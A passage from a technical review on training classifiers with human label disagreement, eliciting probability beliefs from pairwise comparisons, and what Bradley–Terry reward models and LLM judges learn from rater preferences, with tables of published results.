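| CIFAR-10H, averaged over 51 people | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| CIFAR-10S, averaged over 6 people | 1.37 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10H, one person's label at a time | 1.29 | 0.194 |
| CIFAR-10S, one person's label at a time | 1.28 | 0.184 |

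Six people's stated probabilities worked about as well as 51 people's votes. Both did slightly better when training used one randomly chosen person's label at a time instead of the average. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) found the same tendency after cutting CIFAR-10H down to between 5 and 50 votes per picture. Single votes beat averaged labels in all 12 comparisons, but none of the differences was significant after correction for the number of tests.

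Human labels do less well in the calibration column. Giving every class 10% provides no information about a picture, yet it reduced calibration error as much as the averaged human labels did. Label smoothing, which takes a little probability (here 5%) from each hard label and spreads it evenly over the classes, had the lowest error, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. Networks trained on hard labels tend to be overconfident, so almost anything that lowers their confidence improves this measure. The benefit of the raters' information is clearer in the log penalty, where the human labels clearly beat the uninformative ones, although their lead over label smoothing is within the margin of error.

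Stated probabilities helped most when there were very few raters. With one person per picture, a CIFAR-10H label is just a hard label. Networks trained on one person's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.38 on held-out CIFAR-10S pictures, compared with 0.45 for those trained on one person's click. They also had a lower log penalty after adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the pixels designed to mislead a network. The penalty was 12.6 instead of 19.2 with one rater, and 11.6 instead of 14.2 with two.

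Collins and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities were useful. They kept each rater's top two labels, discarded the numbers and gave both labels equal weight. The log penalty rose from 1.28 to 1.30 against the CIFAR-10H votes, and from 2.36 to 2.45 against held-out CIFAR-10S labels. Both differences are smaller than the margins of error, and calibration error against the votes was slightly lower without the numbers (0.180 versus 0.184), though Collins and colleagues conclude that the relative probabilities provide a useful signal. Since the second label was optional, naming one already indicated doubt, and much of the benefit may have come from that choice.

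### The cost in time

Stating probabilities took a median of 32 seconds per picture, while a quick CIFAR-10H label took about 1.8 seconds. The six CIFAR-10S raters therefore spent roughly 192 seconds on a picture and the 51 CIFAR-10H raters about 92, so CIFAR-10S took twice as much labour with about an eighth as many people. Collins and colleagues claim a saving in annotators but not in total time, and they call the extra time a significant limitation. One rater's stated probabilities take as long as about 18 quick labels, so the single-rater results above do not compare equal amounts of work. The method makes more sense where suitable raters are scarce, as in medicine, or where a classifier has to learn from one particular user.

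The 1.8 seconds cover only the labelling, not the training at the start. Peterson and colleagues report that a whole session of 200 pictures took 15 minutes on average, or 4.5 seconds per picture, and at that rate 51 labels take 230 seconds. The 32 seconds also cover only the time spent on a picture, so it would be wrong to compare them with a figure based on the whole session. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), 11 quick responses about an object took 16.5 to 21.1 seconds in total, or 1.5 to 1.9 seconds each, which supports the 1.8-second figure.

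The costs in money were closer. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 per session, or about 38 cents for 51 labels. Collins and colleagues paid a base rate of $8 an hour, or about 43 cents for six answers. The gap is small partly because the CIFAR-10H workers earned only about $6 an hour.

Fifty-one votes may also be more than a project needs. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli trained a language classifier on labels made from random subsets of the votes and measured how much of the improvement over hard labels each subset size achieved.

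| Votes per item | Improvement in matching the vote shares | Improvement in telling which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few votes are enough to estimate the size of the majority, but identifying the ambiguous items takes more. Kohli saw a similar pattern in safety ratings of chatbot conversations. If these figures applied to photographs, 20 quick labels would provide most of the benefit in about 36 seconds, barely longer than one person takes to state probabilities.

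Label smoothing did worse in Kohli's experiment than in Collins and colleagues' experiment. It brought the classifier's probabilities closer to the vote shares, but at every strength Kohli tried, the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and people's disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.64 when the classifier was trained on real vote shares. Smoothing makes a classifier less confident about every item, so the classifier cannot learn from it which items are more uncertain.

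### Yes, no or unsure

In the digit study by Pavlovic and colleagues, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit on each image and gave no numerical estimates. The researchers chose this format partly because survey research finds that people told to select everything that applies tend to stop at the first plausible option. The median session lasted 14.6 minutes and covered about 70 images, or 12.5 seconds per image. With six people per image, that makes about 75 seconds of labour. This is about a third of the 230 seconds for CIFAR-10H when whole sessions are counted, although digits are probably easier to judge than blurred photographs.

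To make a soft label, Pavlovic and colleagues counted each "yes" as 1 and each "unsure" as ½, scaled each rater's answers to add up to 100%, and averaged over raters. Someone who says "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 contributes 67% for 7 and 33% for 1, whether they think the digit is 60% or 95% likely to be a 7. The researchers also tried counting "unsure" as a full "yes", which makes the split 50–50, and the trained networks performed about equally well. The choice of weight therefore seems to matter little for training, so we can't infer from these results what probability people have in mind when they say "unsure".

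Some networks learned from the original labels instead of the new majority answers or the soft labels. Comparing them with the others shows how much correcting the labels helped. The majority answers and the soft labels agree on the likeliest digit, so any improvement from using soft labels instead of majority answers must come from the way soft labels spread probability across digits. The table gives the results for LeNet, the most capable of the three small networks. The accuracy columns show the percentage points gained, counting the new majority answers as correct. The last two columns show the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human soft labels, which is the extra log penalty the network incurs because its probabilities differ from the raters', and is zero when they match exactly.

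| Test images | Accuracy gain from corrected labels | Further gain from soft labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, raters agreed | −0.4 | +1.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Handwritten, raters disagreed | −0.2 | +2.9 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Blended, raters agreed | +14.8 | +4.0 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Blended, raters disagreed | +4.4 | +4.4 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

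Correcting the labels made a large difference only for the blended digits, where a program had assigned the original labels and many didn't match what people saw. Soft labels added a few points of accuracy everywhere, but greatly reduced the divergence only on images that divided the raters. The test sets had only 457 handwritten and 373 blended images, so the smaller accuracy gains are uncertain.

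Experiments with text show a similar pattern. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* compared soft with hard labels on ambiguous CIFAR-10H photographs, sentence pairs and politeness ratings. Soft labels reduced the divergence from the vote shares by 32% on average, including on the politeness data, which had fewer than seven raters per item. Accuracy improved only for the sentence pairs, from 51.8% to 55.3%.

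### The truth or the crowd

Most of these measures reward a network for agreeing with people. If a crowd is confidently wrong about a picture, a network that reproduces the crowd's votes gets an excellent score. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes the related criticism that such measures test the match with human judgments, not the quality of decisions.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) points out that treating the majority answer as the truth creates the opposite problem. Suppose that for each item in a set, 60% of people choose the same label. A network that matches them exactly will be 60% confident, but its top label will always count as correct, so it will appear underconfident by 40 points. Kohli's results show this effect. Measured against majority answers, the calibration error was 0.036 after training on hard labels and 0.098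 after training on soft ones, even though the soft labels brought the classifier much closer to the vote shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found the reverse on CIFAR-10H, where the error was 0.070 after training on majority labels and 0.019 after training on soft ones. People agree about most CIFAR-10 photographs, so the network's overconfidence in its own mistakes probably mattered more there than divided votes.

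*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses one randomly drawn rater's label as the outcome for each item, instead of the majority answer. A network's 60% then means a 60% chance that a randomly chosen rater would give this label, and a network that matches the vote shares exactly is calibrated. But this is still a prediction about the raters rather than about the object in the picture.

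Testing calibration to the truth requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the raters. Handwritten digits have one because the original labels record the digit the writer intended. Pavlovic and colleagues report Brier scores against these labels for the handwritten images that raters disagreed about. LeNet scored 0.454 after training on the majority answers, 0.425 after training on the original labels and 0.370 after training on the soft labels (lower is better, and the worst possible score is 2 because the penalty is summed over all the digits). Including the raters' doubts in the training labels therefore helped the network predict what the writer had meant. Some of the improvement came from recognising more digits, since accuracy rose from 69.8% with majority answers to 73.7% with soft labels, so the Brier scores alone do not show how much calibration improved. The blended digits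 can't be tested this way because they have no writer whose intended digit could serve as the correct answer.

Peterson and colleagues also scored their networks against official labels, on pictures outside CIFAR-10H. Soft labels reduced the log penalty from 0.7 to 0.5 on 50,000 other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 2.9 to 1.8 on a set of less similar pictures. Accuracy rose by only one and two percentage points, respectively. The networks became much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. This is good evidence that vote shares improve a classifier's probabilities, but the test compared them only with hard labels, and smoothing might have achieved some of the same reduction.

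In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) used raters' own confidence scores to make soft labels for tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and for articles debunking misinformation. They tested the classifiers mainly on items where the raters had agreed and been confident, which is a reasonable substitute for the truth but leaves out the difficult cases. Including the scores in the soft labels reduced calibration error from 0.171 to 0.107 on the tweets and from 0.160 to 0.096 on the articles, though label smoothing also reached 0.096 on the articles. The researchers converted the scores to probabilities, with the lowest score becoming 60% and the highest 100%, because this gave the best classifier of the several conversions they tried. Also adjusting each rater's confidence by their agreement with others helped on the tweets but not on the articles.

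A classifier can benefit from human doubt even if the people are poorly calibrated. To check the raters' calibration in CIFAR-10S, researchers could take every label that raters gave a probability of about 70% and count how often it matched the official one. Collins and colleagues report that the raters' top label matched the official label about 84% of the time, but they don't give the average probability that raters assigned to it, so we can't tell whether the raters were overconfident.

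Researchers can check vote shares in the same way. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that if vote shares are calibrated, an option with 60% of the votes should be correct on 60% of such questions. There is no particular reason to expect this. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and 51 raters each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another. If they split 31 to 20, the majority answer is about 99% likely to be correct, although its vote share is only 61%. If raters share errors, the vote share could instead be higher than the probability that the answer is correct. CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10S both come with official labels, so researchers could run these checks without recruiting more raters, though they would have to allow for mistakes in those labels.

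## Mapping an expert's beliefs by asking which of two values is likelier

An image label has only a few possible values, but people also have beliefs about quantities that can fall anywhere in a range, such as next year's rainfall or the best learning rate for a neural network. Statisticians want to include these beliefs in their models before seeing any data, but *Prior knowledge elicitation* concludes that usable tools for obtaining them from experts are still fairly far off. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) propose asking experts only for comparisons, such as "Which of these two values is more likely?" or "Which of these two settings will work better?" They reconstruct the expert's whole probability distribution from many answers.

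Suppose a quantity has three possible values, A, B and C, and an expert gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that when asked which of two values is likelier, the expert picks each with a probability proportional to their belief in it.

| Pair | How often the expert picks each | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 67%, B 33% | 2 to 1 |
| A or C | A 86%, C 14% | 6 to 1 |
| B or C | B 75%, C 25% | 3 to 1 |

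If each pair comes up equally often, A wins about 0.51 of all comparisons, B 0.36 and C 0.13. These shares are flatter than the belief, partly because A appears in only two of the three pairs and so can't win more than 0.67 of all comparisons. But we can recover the belief from the odds within each pair. A is twice as likely as B, which is three times as likely as C, so the probabilities are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1.

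An expert who never errs always picks the likelier value, so the three values' shares of the wins are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. These shares are the same whether the expert believes the probabilities are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 or 0.34, 0.335 and 0.325, because only the ranking affects the answers. The probabilities can therefore be recovered only if the expert's choices are noisy. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) proves more generally that, as the noise approaches zero, any increasing transformation of the belief explains the expert's rankings equally well.

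### From the winners to the belief

For a continuous quantity, write *p*(*x*) for the density of the expert's belief at *x*, meaning how thickly the probability lies there. The method assumes that the expert picks *x* over *x*′ with probability

*W* = *p*(*x*)^(1/*s*) / [*p*(*x*)^(1/*s*) + *p*(*x*′)^(1/*s*)],

where *s* is the noise level. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of the belief as the hidden score. At *s* = 1 the expert chooses in proportion to belief, as in the example, and at lower levels the expert picks the likelier value more reliably.

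If the pairs come evenly from the whole range, the density of the winning values, *p*_w(*x*), is proportional to the average of *W* over all possible opponents *x*′. Mikkola and colleagues work with the gradients of the logarithms of the two densities. A gradient points in the direction in which a density rises fastest, and its length shows how steeply it rises. (Machine-learning papers call this gradient a "score", hence the title, but it has nothing to do with scoring rules.) Their main theorem is that the two gradients point the same way everywhere and differ only by a positive factor that depends on the position:

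∇ log *p*(*x*) = *τ*(*x*) ∇ log *p*_w(*x*), with *τ*(*x*) = *s* × (average of *W*) / (average of *W*(1 − *W*)).

The formula follows from the logistic curve. When log *p*(*x*) rises by a small amount, each *W* rises by *W*(1 − *W*)/*s* times that amount, so the logarithm of the average *W* rises by 1/*τ*(*x*) times the same amount. Near a peak of the belief, *x* already beats almost every opponent and can hardly win more often, so the winners' density is nearly flat even where *p*(*x*) is still rising. The factor *τ*(*x*) is large there to correct for this flattening. If the three values in the example stood for three equally wide intervals on a scale, *τ* would be about 3.4 for A, 2.4 for B and 1.6 for C.

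The method has four steps:

1. Show the expert pairs drawn from a known distribution, and record the winner and loser of each. If the distribution isn't uniform, stretch the scale until it is.
2. Train a diffusion model on the pairs. This kind of network, familiar from image generators, learns to remove random noise from data, and in doing so it learns the gradient of the data's density. In half of the training the loser is hidden behind noise, so that the network also learns the gradient for the winners alone.
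3. Fit a second network to the same answers by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates how many times likelier one value is than another, which is enough to compute *τ*(*x*).
4. Multiply the winners' gradient by the factor, and let a cloud of random points drift uphill along the result with a little random jostling. The points settle into roughly the distribution of the expert's belief.

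The last step is exact only as the noise in the diffusion model approaches zero, and Mikkola and colleagues leave open how large the error is at higher noise levels. The second network in step 3 already provides an estimate of the belief, since the ratios between all pairs of values determine the distribution. Mikkola and colleagues use the network only to compute the factor and leave this simpler estimate out of their main comparisons, so it is unclear how much the diffusion model adds. The factor can be too large or too small if the network is badly tuned or the assumed noise level is wrong, because the overall scale and the tails are hard to estimate by maximum likelihood.

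### Accuracy with simulated experts

In the main experiments, the experts were computer programs that chose by the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise level of 0.78, and the method used the same noise level. Each expert answered 1,000 comparisons for each dimension (quantity) of the belief. The baseline was the 2024 normalizing-flow method, in which a neural network transforms a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into a more complicated one. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true beliefs (lower is better).

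| Belief | Comparisons | Flow method | New method, one constant factor | New method, factor varies with position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent, 2 dimensions | 2,000 | 1.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Ring, 2 dimensions | 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Bell curve, 4 dimensions | 4,000 | 6.12 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| Star, 6 dimensions | 6,000 | 2.25 | 1.55 | 1.28 |
| Four clusters, 10 dimensions | 10,000 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
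| Bell curve, 16 dimensions | 16,000 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The new method reduced the error by more than half in two and four dimensions, but by much less in ten and sixteen. For the ten-dimensional clusters, it did worse than the flow method on a second measure, which compares the distribution of each quantity separately (0.26 against 0.19). It overestimated the factor and made some distributions too narrow, so the reconstructed beliefs were overconfident. The high-dimensional tests also had an advantage over real use, because they drew the pairs from around the centre of the true belief, which a researcher wouldn't know.

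The flow method may be better than the table suggests. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* reports an error of 0.70 for the crescent from only 100 pairs, about half the 1.37 in the later paper's test with 2,000. In the earlier test, the simulated expert's noise had the form the flow method assumes, and a third of the values came from near the centre of the belief. The method also tends to spread the belief too widely when it has many pairs. Its error on the crescent fell to 0.17 when the expert ranked five values at a time and to 0.11 with ten, although ranking ten values is much more work than choosing between two.

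At five seconds per comparison, an expert would need nearly three hours to make 2,000 comparisons and 22 hours to make 16,000. Mikkola and colleagues also show a two-dimensional belief that they recovered from 200 comparisons, and the match looks quite good by eye. They warn that the method needs careful tuning with fewer than about 100 comparisons per dimension.

They went well below that in their one test without a simulated expert. In that test, the language model Claude 3 Haiku answered 220 comparisons about Californian houses described by eight features. The reconstructed belief had roughly the right shape for several features, but its average district had 2,998 people, compared with 1,425 in the real data, and its average household had 4.7 people instead of 3.1. Nobody knows what the language model believed, so these errors could come from its beliefs or from the method.

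### The noise level decides the answer

The method needs to know both the form and the level of the expert's noise. Suppose an expert picks one value over another 73% of the time, which is odds of about 2.7 to 1. At noise level 1 the first value is 2.7 times as likely as the second. At noise level 2 the expert is more erratic, and the same answers imply a ratio of 7.4 to 1, the square of the first. If these are the only two possibilities, the expert's belief in the first is 73% in one case and 88% in the other. The answers in the three-value example are just as ambiguous:

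| Assumed noise level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |

All three rows fit the answers perfectly. More comparisons don't help distinguish them, and neither does requiring probabilities to add up to 1, because any power of a belief can be rescaled to do so.

In other uses of comparisons, the choice of scale is harmless. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that one parameter of its model "can (and must) be fixed", and an arbitrary value works if the aim is to find the best candidates. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates the noise level along with a person's utilities, which is possible because utilities have no natural unit, so an analyst can fix their range and measure the noise against it. Probabilities have a natural unit, so assuming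 the wrong noise level makes them wrong. If a belief follows a bell curve and the analyst assumes twice the real noise, the interval that should hold 90% of the expert's probability holds only 76%. If the analyst assumes half the real noise, it holds 98%.

Mikkola and colleagues tested how much a wrong assumption about noise matters by simulating experts with noise levels from 0.1 to 5 while the method always assumed 0.78. For the crescent, the error was 0.36 at the lowest noise level, 0.37 at 0.78 and 0.60 at the highest. For the ring, the errors were 0.46, 0.39 and 0.45. Changing the form of the noise gave errors between 0.24 and 0.69 across three two-dimensional beliefs, and the researchers call the results relatively robust.

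That is only weak reassurance, because the Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, and these shapes are thin. The ring's band has a standard deviation of 0.125 on a square six units wide. Assuming a level of 0.78 when the real level is 5 should make the band about two and a half times as wide, which moves the probability by only about 0.15 on average. The method's ordinary error is 0.39, so the test could easily miss a mistake that would leave the expert's intervals badly calibrated.

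A researcher can estimate the noise level with outside information. If an expert says that A is three times as likely as B, and picks A 90% of the time, the noise level must be 0.5, because the choice odds of 9 to 1 are the square of the stated odds of 3 to 1. Using this value for other pairs assumes that their noise level is the same. Threshold questions depend less on the noise level, because the odds at which an expert accepts the bet half the time match the expert's belief even if the choices are erratic.

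The wording of the question can also distort the results. Suppose an expert thinks the best setting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and that settings closer to the best one work better. Asked whether 4 or 9 will work better, the expert should choose 4, because there is a 65% chance that the best setting is below 6.5 and therefore closer to 4. If this answer is treated as evidence that 4 is more likely to be the best setting, the estimated distribution will have a hump in the middle even though the expert's belief is flat. Asking which setting is more likely to be the best one avoids the problem.

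### Comparisons by people

Mikkola and colleagues didn't test their method on people, but psychologists have tested a similar one. In *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) taught people to tell fish-farm fish from ocean fish by their height. The heights of the farm fish followed a bell curve with a mean of 4.19 cm and a standard deviation of 0.39 cm. People then saw two fish at a time and, in one version of the question, chose the one more likely to have come from the farm. The chosen fish appeared again in a later round, paired with a slightly altered one. If people choose in proportion to their beliefs, the distribution of chosen fish eventually matches those beliefs, so this procedure needs no correcting factor. At any other noise level *s*, it gives the belief raised to the power 1/*s*.

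After 240 choices per person, the recovered means and standard deviations didn't differ significantly from the true ones under any of three wordings, each tested on about 12 people. A noise level of 0.5 would have shrunk the standard deviation to about 0.28 cm, so people seem to have chosen roughly in proportion to what they had learned. In a second experiment, with narrower distributions (standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.13 cm), the recovered spread tended to be too large. Sanborn and colleagues suspect that people couldn't see small differences in height precisely, but noisier choices would have had the same effect. The researchers could detect the excess only because they had set the true distribution.

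Thomas, Pesonen and Corander (2020), in *Probabilistic Elicitation of Expert Knowledge Through Assessment of Computer Simulations*, used comparisons to measure beliefs that people already held. Five Norwegians saw pairs of simulated groups of 100 voters and chose the one that looked more like a real neighbourhood, separately for Norway and the United States. A single number between 0 and 1 controlled how widely each simulation scattered voters across parties. From 50 pairs, the average belief about this number was 0.42 for Norway and 0.29 for the United States. This order is correct, since Norway has more parties of substantial size. When the same people judged single simulations as realistic or not, the gap was smaller (0.46 and 0.40), partly because some of them rejected nearly everything. Thomas and colleagues treated the odds of each choice as the ratio of the beliefs, which assumes a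 noise level of 1, and they could not check whether the resulting spread was right.

If raters also say how much likelier one outcome is than the other, we don't need to know the noise level. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons*, Por and Budescu (2017) asked people which of two outcomes was likelier and how many times likelier it was, for instance a sunny day with stock-market gains or a sunny day with losses. They converted these ratios into probabilities using geometric means. In both experiments, the resulting probabilities were significantly more accurate than those people gave when asked directly.

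## Pairwise preference labels and the probabilities a reward model learns

An expert who says which of two values is more likely is reporting a belief, whereas raters who compare two AI answers usually say which one they prefer. Developers fit the same Bradley–Terry model to these preferences. The resulting reward model also produces probabilities, but they are probabilities of choices, such as the chance that a rater will pick answer A over answer B.

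A reward model is a network that scores each answer separately. If *d* is A's score minus B's, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the first. If the first scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Adding 100 to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so a single score can't be read as a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends an extra calibration step for any system that needs a confidence level, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe to show.

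For each comparison, the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Suppose ten raters compare A and B, and seven choose A:

| Score gap | Predicted chance of choosing A | Average loss |
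|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.22 |

When a rater chooses A, training raises A's score relative to B's in proportion to the probability the model gave B, and when a rater chooses B, training lowers it in proportion to the probability the model gave A. If raters choose A seven times out of ten, these changes balance when the model gives A a probability of 70%, because seven increases of 0.3 equal three decreases of 0.7.

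### What the loss elicits

This loss is the logarithmic score. It scores the model's predicted probability against the rater's choice, just as a weather forecast is scored against the actual weather. Because the score is strictly proper, the model minimizes its average loss by predicting how often raters choose A. The raters state no probability and are not scored, so the loss gives them no reason to reveal what they believe.

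At best, training recovers how often the pool of raters chooses A, which can be far from their mean belief. If every rater is 51% sure of A and votes for it, training pushes the prediction towards 100%. The score gap also mixes the strength of raters' preferences with the noise in their choices.

The training data rarely include a vote share for any particular pair. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) contrast reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, where each of 130 models took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, a typical answer appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for it, so the network has to generalise from similar answers. If it cannot distinguish 100 pairs, and raters chose the longer answer in 70 of them, its best prediction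 is a 70% chance that raters prefer the longer answer in each pair. That prediction is calibrated even if another group of raters would have been unanimous on each pair.

### When the Bradley–Terry assumption fails

Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the odds are 7 to 3 and 4 to 1, so the odds of A over C must be 28 to 3, or about 90%. Real raters may not follow this pattern. Suppose a third of them rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two-thirds of the group prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is about 17 percentage points away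 from the true share, and collecting more votes doesn't reduce this error.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove what training recovers in such cases. The expected loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true choice frequencies and the model's predictions. The constant comes from disagreement among the raters and is 0.61 in the ten-rater example. If some set of scores fits all the frequencies, training with enough data recovers them for every pair that raters compare. Otherwise, training approaches the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence.

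That average gives more weight to pairs that are compared more often, so the choice of comparisons affects the result. If nearly all the comparisons in the cycle were between A and B, the model would correctly predict 67% for A over B. But it would place C halfway between them and predict only 41% for B over C, although the true figure is also 67%.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on simulated choices among 16 items. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 points on average when the Bradley–Terry assumption held and by 6.6 points when it did not. In both cases the scores approached the same best-fitting values, so more data improved the scores but could not remove the extra error that arose when the assumption did not hold.

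They also prove that the assumption holds whenever the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to appear as the chosen answer than as the rejected one. A developer can make the draws independent by having a strong language model write all the chosen answers and a weak one write all the rejected ones. The scores then measure which model probably wrote an answer and don't reflect anyone's beliefs. The assumption is more doubtful if the chosen answer is an edited version of the rejected one.

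With limited data, two properties determine how well a reward model learns the order of the answers. The margin is the true gap between two scores, and an estimated gap has the right sign if its error is smaller than the margin. Connectivity measures how strongly the comparisons link the scores. If raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, adding 5 to the scores of both A and B changes no prediction about the data but could reverse the order of A and C. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, treating another reward model's preferences as correct.

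| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, so their comparisons are less like the general questions in the test. UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test data was similar to its own. Four datasets are also too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity.

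When two answers differ greatly in quality, their order is easier to learn but the size of the gap is harder to estimate. Moving a prediction from 70% to 71% changes the gap by 0.05, while moving it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70, so a small error in an extreme choice rate becomes a large error in the gap. For this reason, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers that are fairly close in quality. They also argue that developers don't need accurate probabilities if the reward model only has to pick the best of several answers, because any scores in the right order will do.

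### Judge models that predict the split

Developers also use language models as judges that read both answers and give a verdict. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained such judges to output an estimate of the percentage of raters who would prefer answer B. This avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption, since the judge considers each pair as a whole and its predictions can form a cycle.

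Li and colleagues train the judge differently depending on how many votes each pair has. If several raters have compared each pair, the judge learns from examples to write the vote share. If each pair has only one vote, the judge learns by reinforcement. It writes a probability *p* and receives a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the rater preferred B and 0 otherwise. This reward is one minus the Brier score, and Li and colleagues prove that the judge maximises its expected reward by always giving the true share of raters who prefer B. They also tried a logarithmic reward, with the penalty capped so that a confident mistake could not make it infinite. Under either rule, an answer without a readable number receives the minimum reward.

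To compare the methods on the same number of votes, the experiment used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each for learning from vote shares, and 50,000 prompts with one vote each for reinforcement learning. The test used 1,000 other prompts with ten votes each. The table gives the squared error of the predicted share and the calibration error for two judges, based on Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Lower is better for both errors.

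| Method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, calibration error | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability, no training | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Learning from vote shares | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Reinforcement, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

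Training on single votes with the Brier reward gave the lowest squared error for both judges. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of prompts, but the training method changed too, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Temperature scaling, which only divides the judge's raw outputs by one number chosen on separate data, had a slightly lower calibration error on Gemma. The best squared error, 0.076, still corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Chance variation in ten votes can account for at most 0.025 of that squared error.

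Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. When Li and colleagues swapped the two answers, the Qwen judge gave consistent verdicts on 50% of pairs before training and 90% after training with the Brier reward. Order cannot affect a Bradley–Terry reward model because it scores each answer separately.

The votes in the main experiment came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, playing randomly chosen characters, rather than from people. On a separate set of 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three human experts, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward matched the majority's choice 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test measured only agreement with the majority, so it doesn't show whether the judge's percentages match how people's votes split.

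### Several reward functions instead of one

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model can produce a language model that almost never gives the answer a minority of raters prefer. In the standard form of reinforcement learning, a penalty of strength *β* keeps the language model close to its starting point. The optimal language model multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is A's reward minus B's. If 70% of raters prefer A, *d* is 0.85. If the two answers also start out equally likely, the trained model favours A by 70 to 30 at *β* = 1, but by about 4,800 to 1 at *β* = 0.1.

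*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward functions, each of which then guides its own language model. Each function has a weight, which counts entirely toward the answer it scores higher. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the total weight counted toward each answer equals the share of raters who prefer it. It is *ε*-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the two is at most *ε*. In the three-way cycle, three functions of equal weight, one for each group's ranking, would match the raters exactly.

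A small set of reward functions can approximately match the raters' vote shares, for the same reason that a small poll can estimate public opinion. Suppose we could pick *k* raters at random and copy each one's preferences into a reward function. If a share *p* of all raters prefer A, the sample's share has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). At least one sample must have an error no larger than the average, so some set of about 1/(4*ε*) functions is *ε*-pairwise calibrated. Twenty-five functions are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points, and 100 are enough for 5 points. The proof doesn't provide a way to find these functions, because nobody observes a rater's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfect match is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with every vote share known.

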